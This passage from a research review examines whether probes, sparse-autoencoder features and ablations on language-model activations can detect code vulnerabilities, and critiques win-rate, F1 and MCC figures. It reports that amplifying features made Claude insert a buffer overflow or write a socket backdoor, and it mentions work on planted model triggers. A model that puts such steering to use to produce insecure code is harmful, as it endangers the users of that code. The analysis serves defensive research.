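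Subtracting one score from the other removes $b$, so the win-rate depends only on the shift and the noise. Two versions of different functions have different baselines, so the AUROC depends on all three parts. If the baselines and the noise follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, then

$$\text{win-rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)}}\right)$$

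where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

A win-rate of 0.87 requires $d/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_e) = 1.13$, so $\sigma_e$ is about $0.63d$. An AUROC of 0.648 requires $d/(\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}) = 0.38$, so the combined standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$ is about $1.86d$. Subtracting the noise variance gives $\sigma_b \approx 1.75d$. The baselines of two randomly chosen functions therefore typically differ by more than the flaw adds, and a harmless function with a high baseline easily outscores a vulnerable one with a low baseline. Even the best threshold would label only about 61% of functions correctly.

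The calculation is only illustrative, because the 87% comes from the difference of means on raw activations and the 0.648 from a logistic regression on activations reduced to 50 dimensions. The calculation also assumes that every flaw causes the same shift, which is unlikely. But the projections onto $u$ itself show the same pattern. When Melo and colleagues plotted the score of each flawed function against that of its fix, the points lay close to the diagonal, and most of the differences were small and positive.

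Melo and colleagues conclude that the models encode vulnerability as a relation between two pieces of code rather than as a category. But the model never reads the two versions together, so each activation depends on one function alone. The derivation shows that an absolute signal added to a large baseline would give the same results. If the signal is absolute, a detector that could estimate the baseline would be able to judge isolated functions well.

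A typical security fix leaves most of a function's text unchanged. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small code model, and compared its summary vectors for flawed and fixed functions from PrimeVul. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9988. The vectors of unrelated functions can also be very similar, so this figure alone doesn't show how little the fixes changed.

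A better estimate of the baseline would not help with functions that nobody can judge in isolation. *Mono* (2025) calls their fixes "undecidable patches", because the original code looks valid and even experts often see the flaw only after reading the patch. In one example, a commit adds a boundary check before a call to a decoding function. The check could fix a serious flaw, or the programmer could have been overly cautious about what the decoding function does.

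### A good scanner that ranks fixes the wrong way round

A detector can also separate vulnerable functions from safe ones fairly well but fail to rank a flawed function above its fix. In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the weights of Qwen3.5-4B to score single functions, so their detector is not a probe on a frozen model. With ordinary training on labelled functions, it reached an AUROC of 0.804 on 7,270 test functions. Yet it scored the vulnerable version above the patched one in only 32.8% of 271 pairs, which is much worse than guessing.

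The AUROC is higher than in Melo and colleagues' experiment partly because the safe functions are different. Melo and colleagues compared vulnerable functions with repaired ones, whose baselines are the same on average. Only 322 of the 7,270 functions here are vulnerable, and most of the rest are unrelated code. If vulnerabilities cluster in long functions that handle memory, a detector can reach a high AUROC by recognising such functions, without detecting any flaws. Ranking these functions by their number of tokens alone gives an AUROC of 0.688, but ranks the flawed function above its fix in only 16.6% of the pairs.

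Zhao and colleagues suggest that their model treated newly added safety checks as signs of risk. Code that handles dangerous input tends to contain many bounds checks, so a check can indicate danger when comparing different functions. But between a flawed function and its fix, the version with the extra check is usually the safe one, so a detector that gives checks a single fixed weight can't get both comparisons right.

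Their remedy was to add a second training task. Each vulnerable function forms a group with its patched version and up to two unchanged functions from the same file, and the model has to rank the vulnerable one first. If $s_0$ is the vulnerable function's score, the loss for the group is

$$\log \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_0$$

where the sum covers the whole group. Adding the same amount $a$ to every score raises both terms by $a$ and leaves the loss unchanged. The model therefore gains nothing on this task by learning a project's style or the general riskiness of a file, for the same reason that $b$ disappeared from the win-rate above.

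The added task raised the win-rate from 32.8% to 47.6%, with an AUROC of 0.814. Doubling the weight of the ranking task raised the win-rate to 52.8% but lowered the AUROC by 0.026, and halving the weight gave a win-rate of 35.8%. Even after training aimed directly at the problem, the detector ranked these pairs at close to chance.

### Before an edit and after an edit

The 87% win-rate could also reflect changes that fixes share but that have nothing to do with security. The difference $\bar v - \bar s$ is also the average of the individual differences $v_i - s_i$, so the direction $u$ is the average security fix in reverse and includes anything the fixes have in common. If every fix also added a comment with a bug number, $u$ would include that comment, and the win-rate would rise. Melo and colleagues concede that their direction may capture general signs of code change. Testing this would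 require pairs from ordinary edits, such as refactoring, and the only comparable dataset they found has 16 examples, in C++.

The transfer between families of flaws doesn't resolve the objection, because programmers often repair flaws as different as a buffer overflow and an information leak by adding a condition and an early return. A direction that detected recently added conditions would transfer well too.

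The linear probe of Cichoń and Dmitruk, which ranked about 81% of their pairs correctly, provides the closest available test. They looked separately at pairs in which the patch had changed the length very little and at those in which it had removed code:

| Pairs | Linear probe, median of 67 models | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 5% of each other (564 pairs) | 78% | 64% |
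| Patch removed code (125 pairs) | 55% | 45% |

The first row shows that the probe uses more than length. The second row supports the edit objection, because a probe that recognised the flaw itself should also work when the fix only deletes code. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probe depends on code that patches add. This may still be relevant to security, since a missing check is often what makes a function vulnerable. But such a probe would also give a high score to a function that needs no check because its caller has already made one.

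In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, and a length cue that strong could produce a win-rate as high as the one Melo and colleagues report. In DeltaSecommits, however, vulnerable code is 20% longer on average, so a length cue could point the opposite way. The AUROC barely changed when Melo and colleagues removed the effect of length, but that result is for functions judged alone, so it doesn't settle what produces the win-rate.

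Commits that introduce a vulnerability would allow a clearer test, because the flawed version comes after the edit. A direction that tracks vulnerability should still score the flawed version higher, while one that tracks whether code comes before an edit should score the safe version higher.

Another reason for caution is that ranking accuracy may fall on new data. Melo and colleagues ranked 87% to 88% of pairs correctly when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset, whereas Wiryadi's probes ranked only 61% to 67% correctly on a new dataset with unfamiliar weakness types. The studies also differ in language, pooling and amount of training data, so the drop has several possible causes. Unfamiliar weakness types alone probably don't explain it, because accuracy fell only a few points when Melo and colleagues changed the family of flaws within one dataset. Accuracy also seems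 to depend on how the pairs were collected. When Zhao and colleagues built their ranking groups from patched versions alone, the resulting detector ranked 56%, 81% and 63% of pairs correctly in three test sets.

### Scoring a verdict on paired functions

Given a flawed function and its fix, a detector that labels each function separately can flag only the flawed version (the correct result), flag both, clear both, or flag only the fixed version. A single score such as F1 combines these outcomes, and Cichoń and Dmitruk examined what the combined score measures.

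They compared real models with an imaginary one that flags every function with the same probability $p$, whatever the code contains. It flags both versions in a share $p^2$ of pairs and clears both in $(1-p)^2$. It gets a pair right as often as it reverses one, with probability $p(1-p)$ each. Its F1 on equal numbers of flawed and fixed functions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

This rises with $p$ and reaches 0.67 when the imaginary model flags everything. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives what Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score, which is zero for every value of $p$. Their results for five models on 1,000 pairs show how much the choice of score matters:

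| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

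GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder get almost the same share of pairs right, but their F1 scores are far apart because GPT-5.2 flags most functions and Qwen3-Coder doesn't. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, and only 0.16 with the share it got right. Other choices that differ between published evaluations had less effect. For example, having a second language model extract the verdict changed the share of correct pairs by a median of 0.1 percentage points.

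The share of correct pairs can also be misleading. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models scored below that. The net score avoids this problem, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models.

Plain accuracy also avoids the problem with F1 when there are equal numbers of flawed and fixed functions. Accuracy is then exactly 50% plus half the net score, so a net score of 0.22 means an accuracy of 61%. The criticism of F1 therefore doesn't apply to the main measure that Lbath and Amini report for REVA, which is accuracy on balanced pairs.

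### Judging one function with more context

In REVA, Lbath and Amini try to make absolute judgements with a probe, and they give the model much more than the function. Their prompt includes a threat model of the project, which describes what an attacker can control and which inputs reach the surrounding module. It also contains warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, the places that call the function, and types and neighbouring functions from the same file. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which only 601 belong to the function. This context could in principle help with both difficulties above, by showing how risky the surrounding code normally is and whether a caller has already checked the input.

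REVA runs the language model once on this prompt and generates no text. It keeps the activations of the function's own tokens at four layers, compresses them, and combines them into one score by attention pooling. The training loss has one term for labelling each function correctly and another for ranking each vulnerable function above its benign counterpart. After training, REVA scores one function at a time, without a counterpart.

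Lbath and Amini tested it on the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set. The last row below adds what the normal model in the derivation predicts with the best threshold:

| Language model | Accuracy | Both versions correct | Reversed | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% | 20.2% | 2.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 40.0% |
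| Normal model | 61% | 22% | 1% | 39% |

The close match is partly luck, since the derivation used figures from other data and another kind of probe. But REVA's errors are the kind that large baselines would produce. When REVA labels the two versions differently, it is right about nine times in ten. In roughly three-quarters of pairs, however, both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Lbath and Amini take the low share of reversed pairs as a sign that the probe captures the vulnerability itself. A probe that detected added checks would also reverse few pairs, so the edit objection applies here too.

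REVA was 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than yes-or-no answers from the same language models on the same prompt, which were close to guessing. VulTriage, a detector that calls a language model several times and has it write out its reasoning, reached 59.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash. This was not significantly different from REVA's accuracy, but VulTriage took about six minutes per function, compared with about one second for REVA. With the other two models, VulTriage was five to six points less accurate than REVA. VulTriage's published accuracy with GPT-4o is higher, at 63.6%, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it.

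REVA's net scores of 0.18 to 0.20 are also higher than the best score, 0.14, among the seven commercially hosted models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on 200 PrimeVul pairs. REVA had an advantage, because its probe was trained on 3,789 labelled PrimeVul pairs, while the hosted models received only a prompt.

Lbath and Amini then removed parts of REVA one by one and measured its accuracy on the validation set. Attention pooling mattered more than context. Removing information about the surrounding project lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and keeping only the function lowered it by 1.9 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. PrimeVul may be poorly suited to showing a benefit from context, because one of its labelling rules selects commits that changed a single function. Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions.

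Removing the ranking term made no significant difference either, although a similar term helped Zhao and colleagues considerably. The training data probably explains the different results. REVA's training set pairs every vulnerable function with a benign version, so a model can learn the contrast between them from the labels alone. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary training set consisted mostly of unrelated safe functions. When they added the patched and unchanged functions to it as plain labelled examples, with no ranking term, the win-rate on the 271 pairs rose from 32.8% to 55.7%.

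An accuracy of 60% is far too low for a scanner. At its best setting, REVA flags about 60% of vulnerable functions and 40% of fixed ones. If those rates held on PrimeVul's full test set, where fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable, only about one in 25 flagged functions would be vulnerable. REVA may flag ordinary functions less often than freshly repaired ones, which would improve that figure, but Lbath and Amini tested it only on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions.

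## Sparse-autoencoder features for bugs, security flaws and backdoors

A linear probe trained on labelled code can end up detecting the habits of people who write patches rather than the flaws they fix. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels, so those habits are a less likely explanation when one of its features responds to insecure code. The idea dates to May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues reported such features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

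### How researchers find and name a feature

An SAE first learns its dictionary from a model's activations on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, too many to inspect one by one. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A researcher can find candidate features by running flawed code through the model and listing the most active ones, but many of these respond only to syntax, punctuation or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore used sets of examples and kept the features active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For SQL injection, the positive examples could be queries that concatenate user input, and the negative ones could be the same queries with placeholders. Templeton and colleagues searched for their unsafe-code feature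 by fitting a linear classifier to the feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable code. Labels therefore helped select this feature but did not affect the dictionary.

After naming a candidate feature, the researcher tests it on near misses, inputs that resemble the feature's strongest examples but lack the named property. For a supposed SQL injection feature, these could include safe queries and prose about databases.

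Such tests show what a feature responds to, but not whether it affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers fix ("clamp") the feature's strength at a chosen value $c$ while the model runs, which changes the activation to

$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's normal strength and $d_i$ its direction. The other features stay the same, and so does the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token. They usually needed values outside the natural range, up to ten times the highest strength they had observed, in either direction. At around a hundred times, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

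### Code errors, insecure code and backdoors in Claude 3 Sonnet

The feature that Templeton and colleagues tested most thoroughly responds to errors in code. In a Python function, `add(left, right)`, that returns `left + rihgt`, the feature became active at the misspelled variable. It did the same in C and Scheme but stayed inactive when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, so it doesn't detect typos in general. It also responded to a division by zero and to a call to repeat a word −1 times. In ordinary text, it was active on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and attempts to add a string to a number. Only some of these errors matter for security. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error.

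Clamping the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct function. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the result that the misspelled function would have returned without the typo. If the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, although this depended on details of the prompt.

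The unsafe-code feature responds to security vulnerabilities in code, to prose about them, and to images of people bypassing security measures, even though the SAE learned only from text. Clamping it to five times its maximum introduced a buffer overflow into a short C program:

```c
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);  // normal output
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1));      // with the feature amplified
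```

A C string ends with a zero byte that `strlen` does not count, so the amplified version reserves one byte too few for the copy. It also leaves out the line that frees the memory.

The third feature responds to discussions of backdoors. It also activated on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature, Claude wrote a program that opens a network port and sends user input to it, with variable names such as `socket_backdoor`. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) is about finding a trigger that somebody has planted in the model itself, which is a different task from finding backdoors in code.

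No single keyword or punctuation mark could explain activity across code, prose and images. Another of Templeton and colleagues' features shows that a feature can track what code does. It responds to functions that add numbers. It was also active on a function `bar` that did nothing but call another function, `foo`, when `foo` performed addition, but not when `foo` performed multiplication. Templeton and colleagues do not report an equally strict test of the unsafe-code feature, such as comparing its activity on the same risky line with and without a check elsewhere in the program.

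This breadth is also a problem for a vulnerability detector, because a feature that responds to prose about vulnerabilities might respond to a comment in safe code that warns against SQL injection. The backdoor evidence comes from discussions and from a program with "backdoor" in its variable names, so it is unclear whether the feature would activate on an unlabeled line that returns a whole table for one secret name. Templeton and colleagues do not measure how often either feature is active on safe code or how many flaws it misses.

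They also warn against concluding much from the mere existence of such features. Varied training text includes many descriptions of insecure code, so it would be surprising if a model trained on it had no features for the subject. They describe the features as plausibly useful for safety but say that their work does not show that any of them is. They are more interested in when the features activate.

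### Whether a name fits most activations

A feature's name usually comes from its strongest examples, which may be unrepresentative. The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection about a feature that Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge. By their own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active. The name fits only when the feature is very strongly active, which is less than 10% of activations by the post's estimate from a graph. If the code-error feature behaves similarly, flagging code whenever it is active would produce too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors.

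The post has no measurements for the code-error feature, and the ratings it relies on cover four features with simple meanings, none of them about code. One reader replied that weak activations matter less because removing them changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. That reasonably supports the name as a description of the feature's main effect on the model, but a detector needs a threshold, and its error rates at that threshold are unknown.

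A better naming test would cover the whole range of activation strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tests each feature on 50 texts spread across ten levels of activation strength and 50 texts on which the feature is inactive. A language model predicts which texts activate the feature, using only its description, so a name that fits only the top examples should score poorly. Describing and testing 540 features cost about $50, so researchers could easily do the same for code features.

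The post also checks whether 22 safety-related features from the 1-million dictionary have counterparts in the published list for the 34-million one. Only seven do, and the missing ones include the features for phishing and for the word "vulnerability". A reader pointed out that the published list is probably incomplete, so the real number may be higher. Even so, the lack of an SAE feature for some type of flaw is only weak evidence that the model's activations contain no information about it.

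### Bug features in smaller open models

An SAE only works for the model and layer whose activations it was trained on. Claude's dictionary therefore can't be used on CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, and researchers have to show separately that code models have similar features. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that they might, using a method without SAEs. It found that a direction for security concepts often indicated a flaw while a code model was generating it.

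Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for error features in Gemma-2-2b, a small general model from Google. They gave it simple Python problems and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. They then searched all 26 layers for features that predicted whether the resulting program would pass its tests.

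Tahimic and Cheng's best feature for failing programs had an F1 of 0.821, which they call reliable, but its AUROC was only about 0.6. It flagged 98.5% of the failing programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged did fail. If about 70% of all the programs failed, flagging every program would give about the same F1. When they made the model's output more random, F1 rose to 0.986, but this could be because more programs failed. The feature's direction also made tokens such as "None" more likely, along with several unrelated foreign words, so it doesn't represent a single clear concept.

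Amplifying a different feature, which was more often active when the program would be correct, repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. Since the broken outputs were mostly comments or empty text, the model may need the direction to write code at all, rather than to write it correctly.

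Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, classified finished code instead. They used existing SAEs for every layer of two general models, GPT-2 Small (24,576 features per layer) and Gemma 2B (16,384). The data were pairs of buggy Java functions and their repaired versions: 488 from Defects4J, 90 from GitBug-Java and 162 from a Java version of HumanEval with artificial bugs. Most of the bugs are ordinary faults, such as a function that adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows.

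For each feature $j$, they calculated the average size of the change between the buggy and the repaired version across $N$ training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{repaired}_i)\right|$$

They kept the features with the largest changes and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Because the formula ignores the direction of each change, a feature that rises in half the repairs and falls in the other half can still rank highly. The method therefore selects features that are sensitive to edits, and the random forest has to find any consistent connection with bugs.

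Melo and colleagues' best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java (with Gemma), 0.76 on Defects4J (with GPT-2) and 0.67 on HumanEval (with Gemma). These were higher than the scores of classifiers trained on weighted word counts and of three fine-tuned models, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT. The GitBug-Java test set was small, at 20% of 90 pairs, or about 36 functions. The HumanEval score is no better than the score from labelling every function buggy. Melo and colleagues tried every layer and several numbers of features but describe no validation set for choosing among them, so some of the best scores may be due to chance.

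The paper illustrates the method with two features that are active near the faulty lines, but it does not test near misses or change the features' strengths. It also cites evidence that SAEs can find features in a transformer with random weights that look as interpretable as those in a trained one. It acknowledges that its own features could therefore reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics.

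### Training the dictionary on vulnerability labels

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did use code models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, alongside the general models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that a model's activations contain a vulnerability signal but that information about what the code does overwhelms it, which they call "signal submersion". Their evidence is the ratio

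$$\rho = \frac{\|\bar v - \bar s\|}{\|\bar h\|}$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar s$ are the mean activations of vulnerable and safe code and $\bar h$ is the mean of all activations. In deep layers, $\rho$ is below 5%.

This figure doesn't show that the signal is hard to read, because adding the same large vector $k$ to every activation would make $\rho$ much smaller, but a linear probe could cancel the change by subtracting $w \cdot k$ from its constant $b$. The difficulty depends on how much the activations vary along the vulnerability direction, relative to the distance between the two means. Shan and colleagues also measure this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which peaks in intermediate layers and then falls. The peak is better evidence for probing the middle layers of a model, and it is consistent with where Wiryadi's probes worked best.

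SAGE leaves the language model unchanged and saves the activation of the last token at each layer. For each layer, it trains an SAE with 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers. A feature's strength is zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and above the threshold it keeps its full value, so that weak signals don't shrink further. A linear classifier then predicts from these strengths whether the code is vulnerable. The SAE and the classifier learn together by minimising

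$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The first two terms are standard for an SAE, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ approximates the share of active features. The last term penalises wrong labels and gives more weight to the rarer class.

The added term makes the features depend on the labels, since SAGE uses $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0$, changing the labels would not change the dictionary. A feature that is active mainly on vulnerable code may therefore be a product of the training, so it no longer counts as a discovery about the language model. The encoder and classifier together are in effect a neural network with one hidden layer. For CodeLlama-7B, that layer has 65,536 units, while the BigVul training set has only 16,296 functions.

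Shan and colleagues found that about 220 features were enough to reach 95% of SAGE's best performance. They selected these features for being active on vulnerable samples but not on safe ones, and left describing them in words to future work. They also acknowledge that SAGE may still learn shortcuts.

### Absolute scores and relative gains

The main measure for SAGE is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. Shan and colleagues report gains of 319% and 318%, but the two correspond to very different levels of performance.

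The 319% gain is on BigVul, where SAGE with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.766 and the best competitor in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.183. Claude received only a prompt, while SAGE had thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset. With Mistral-7B, the gain was 8%, because a detector called ReVD scored 0.67 with that model.

The 318% gain is a rise in MCC from 0.028 to 0.118 on PreciseBugs, with test samples from after January 2023. In that test, 25% of the samples SAGE flagged were vulnerable, compared with about 21% of the whole test set. With CodeLlama-7B, SAGE raised the signal-to-noise ratio on PreciseBugs by a factor of 12.7, but its MCC with that model was only 0.105.

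Wrong labels are another reason to be cautious about the high BigVul scores. If only 25% of BigVul's vulnerability labels are correct, as Ding and colleagues estimated, a detector that recognised only real vulnerabilities would flag about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable, but SAGE flagged 69% to 78% of them. Shan and colleagues removed near-duplicates between the training and test sets, but this would not correct wrong labels. Unless their version of the dataset has much better labels, SAGE must be recognising something else that these functions share. On PrimeVul, where the labels are far more accurate, SAGE's MCC was between 0.21 and 0.24.

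### Comparing SAEs with plain probes

An SAE adds a lot of complexity, so it matters whether a plain linear probe on the same activations would do as well. Templeton and colleagues compared seven of their features with directions calculated from one or two positive and negative examples. Changing the activations along the simple direction worked about as well for two of the features, but for the other five, including code errors, only the SAE feature had the intended effect. They note that a direction based on more examples might do better. Melo and colleagues' Java study didn't test a probe on raw activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAE helped.

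Shan and colleagues do include a linear probe, which they describe as logistic regression on the frozen model's representations without specifying the layer. They also tested an SAE trained without the classification term. The table gives the range of MCC across the four language models:

| Dataset | Linear probe | SAE trained without labels | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
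| PrimeVul | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| PreciseBugs | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The SAEs score higher throughout, but the PreciseBugs scores are not directly comparable, because the recall values for both kinds of SAE fit a test set with 579 vulnerable samples, while most of the probe's values fit one with only 94. The PrimeVul row also probably contains an error, since it lists an MCC of 0.24 for CodeLlama-7B, but the precision and recall reported with it imply 0.22.

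On PrimeVul, much of the difference comes from the threshold. With CodeLlama-7B, the probe caught 70% of the vulnerable functions but flagged 24% of the safe ones, while SAGE caught 32% and flagged 3%. SAGE has the higher MCC because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones 44 to 1, but the probe has the higher balanced accuracy (73% to 65%), which weights both classes equally.

The probe can be compared more fairly with the SAEs by using a stricter threshold to match their false-alarm rates. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, it would catch about 29% of vulnerable functions at the false-alarm rate of the SAE trained without labels, which also caught 29%. At SAGE's lower false-alarm rate, the probe would catch about 27%, compared with SAGE's 32%. On PrimeVul, then, the SAE trained without labels may offer no improvement over the probe, and training on the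 labels may add a few percentage points.

On BigVul, SAGE and the probe both caught about 77% of the functions labelled vulnerable, but SAGE flagged 1% of the safe ones and the probe flagged 13%. SAGE clearly fits those labels better, and the threshold doesn't explain the difference. The reason could be the sparse dictionary, or that a large neural network can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe. Testing an ordinary network of the same size, without the reconstruction and sparsity terms, would separate these explanations, but Shan and colleagues did not do this.

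Results outside code are also mixed. Across the 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers on SAE features did worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports better results with SAE features than with raw activations on most of its tasks, after summing each feature over the text and converting the total to on or off. SAEs may be at a disadvantage because they discard information. For example, the SAE in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) keeps only 64 features per token and sets the rest to zero.

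A classifier built on SAE features can still learn surface cues. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, found that SAE features were susceptible to dataset shortcuts.

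## Which heads and neurons carry the signal, tested by removing them

A classifier trained on raw activations or SAE features can succeed with information that the language model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of probing. For example, a model may encode that the flawed lookup function joins two strings because this helps it predict the next token. A probe could use that signal to detect SQL injection, while the model's output about whether the code is vulnerable depends on something else, such as the table name `users`.

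### Removing and replacing parts of a model

To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations while it runs and see whether its output changes. Templeton and colleagues did this when they amplified a feature and Claude wrote a buffer overflow. Ablation removes something instead. If a probe's direction $w$ has length one, a researcher can remove it from an activation with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

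Afterwards $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every function, so the probe gives them all the same score. If the model's verdicts stay the same, they did not depend on that direction. But other directions may contain the same information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a way to remove those too, called *amnesic probing*, which trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property.

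Researchers can also ablate a head, a neuron or a whole layer by replacing its output with zero or with its average over a dataset. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that deleting part of a model can put it into a state that never occurred in training. The model may then fail because the state is unfamiliar, even if the deleted part had nothing to do with the task. Replacing the output with its average keeps it closer to normal and removes only what varies between inputs.

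Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. A researcher could run the model on the fixed lookup function, save one layer's output at the last token, and insert it at the last token while the model runs on the flawed version. If the verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", the inserted output contains information that affects the verdict. The two functions differ only in the query, whereas patching between unrelated functions would also transfer information about their topic, length and style.

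Both methods need controls, because general damage to a model can also change its answers. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, whereas removing the same number of random neurons does only limited damage. A researcher who removes supposed vulnerability neurons should therefore check that the model still works on other tasks, and that removing other, randomly chosen neurons from the same layer has less effect. This comparison needs more than one random set, because a set can happen to include neurons that the model depends on heavily, as a few did in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which uses up to 320 random sets per comparison.

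Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a model uses a component, not what the component represents. If a model classified code by its length, removing the neurons that track length would badly disrupt its classifications.

### Detecting flaws by missing safeguards

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, applied these methods to Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers with eight attention heads each. Without any further training, the model classified 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C/C++ functions from PrimeVul. Al Atiiq and colleagues then scored each head by how differently it behaved on vulnerable and safe functions, using only functions that the model had classified correctly:

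$$I = (\bar m_V - \bar m_S) + 0.5\,(\bar H_S - \bar H_V)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. The subscripts $V$ and $S$ stand for vulnerable and safe functions. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code.

The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and propose that they respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when they are inactive. This is plausible because many flaws consist of a missing check, and Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe also seemed to depend on the code that patches add.

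However, the evidence that these heads respond to safeguards is thin. The score measures how concentrated a head's attention is, not which tokens receive it, so a head focused on a return statement could score the same as one focused on a bounds check. Al Atiiq and colleagues call the heads' roles hypotheses and leave testing them on minimal code examples to future work.

They also removed parts of the model, replacing the activations of whole layers with their averages and setting those of neurons and heads to zero.

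| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row is the only reported ablation of one of the five safety detectors. With that head removed, the model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had previously caught and still cleared 95.1% of the safe ones. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. If the model flags code when these heads are inactive, removing one should make it flag more safe functions and keep flagging the vulnerable ones. This head ranked only fifth and may not represent the others, and the table has no result for the top-ranked head.

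The paper is also inconsistent about the model's default answer. Its account of missing safeguards works only if the model answers "vulnerable" unless it finds a familiar safe pattern. But Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude from the layer ablations that the default is neutral or safe and that layer 11 pushes the answer toward "vulnerable". Most of the ablation results fit the second explanation better.

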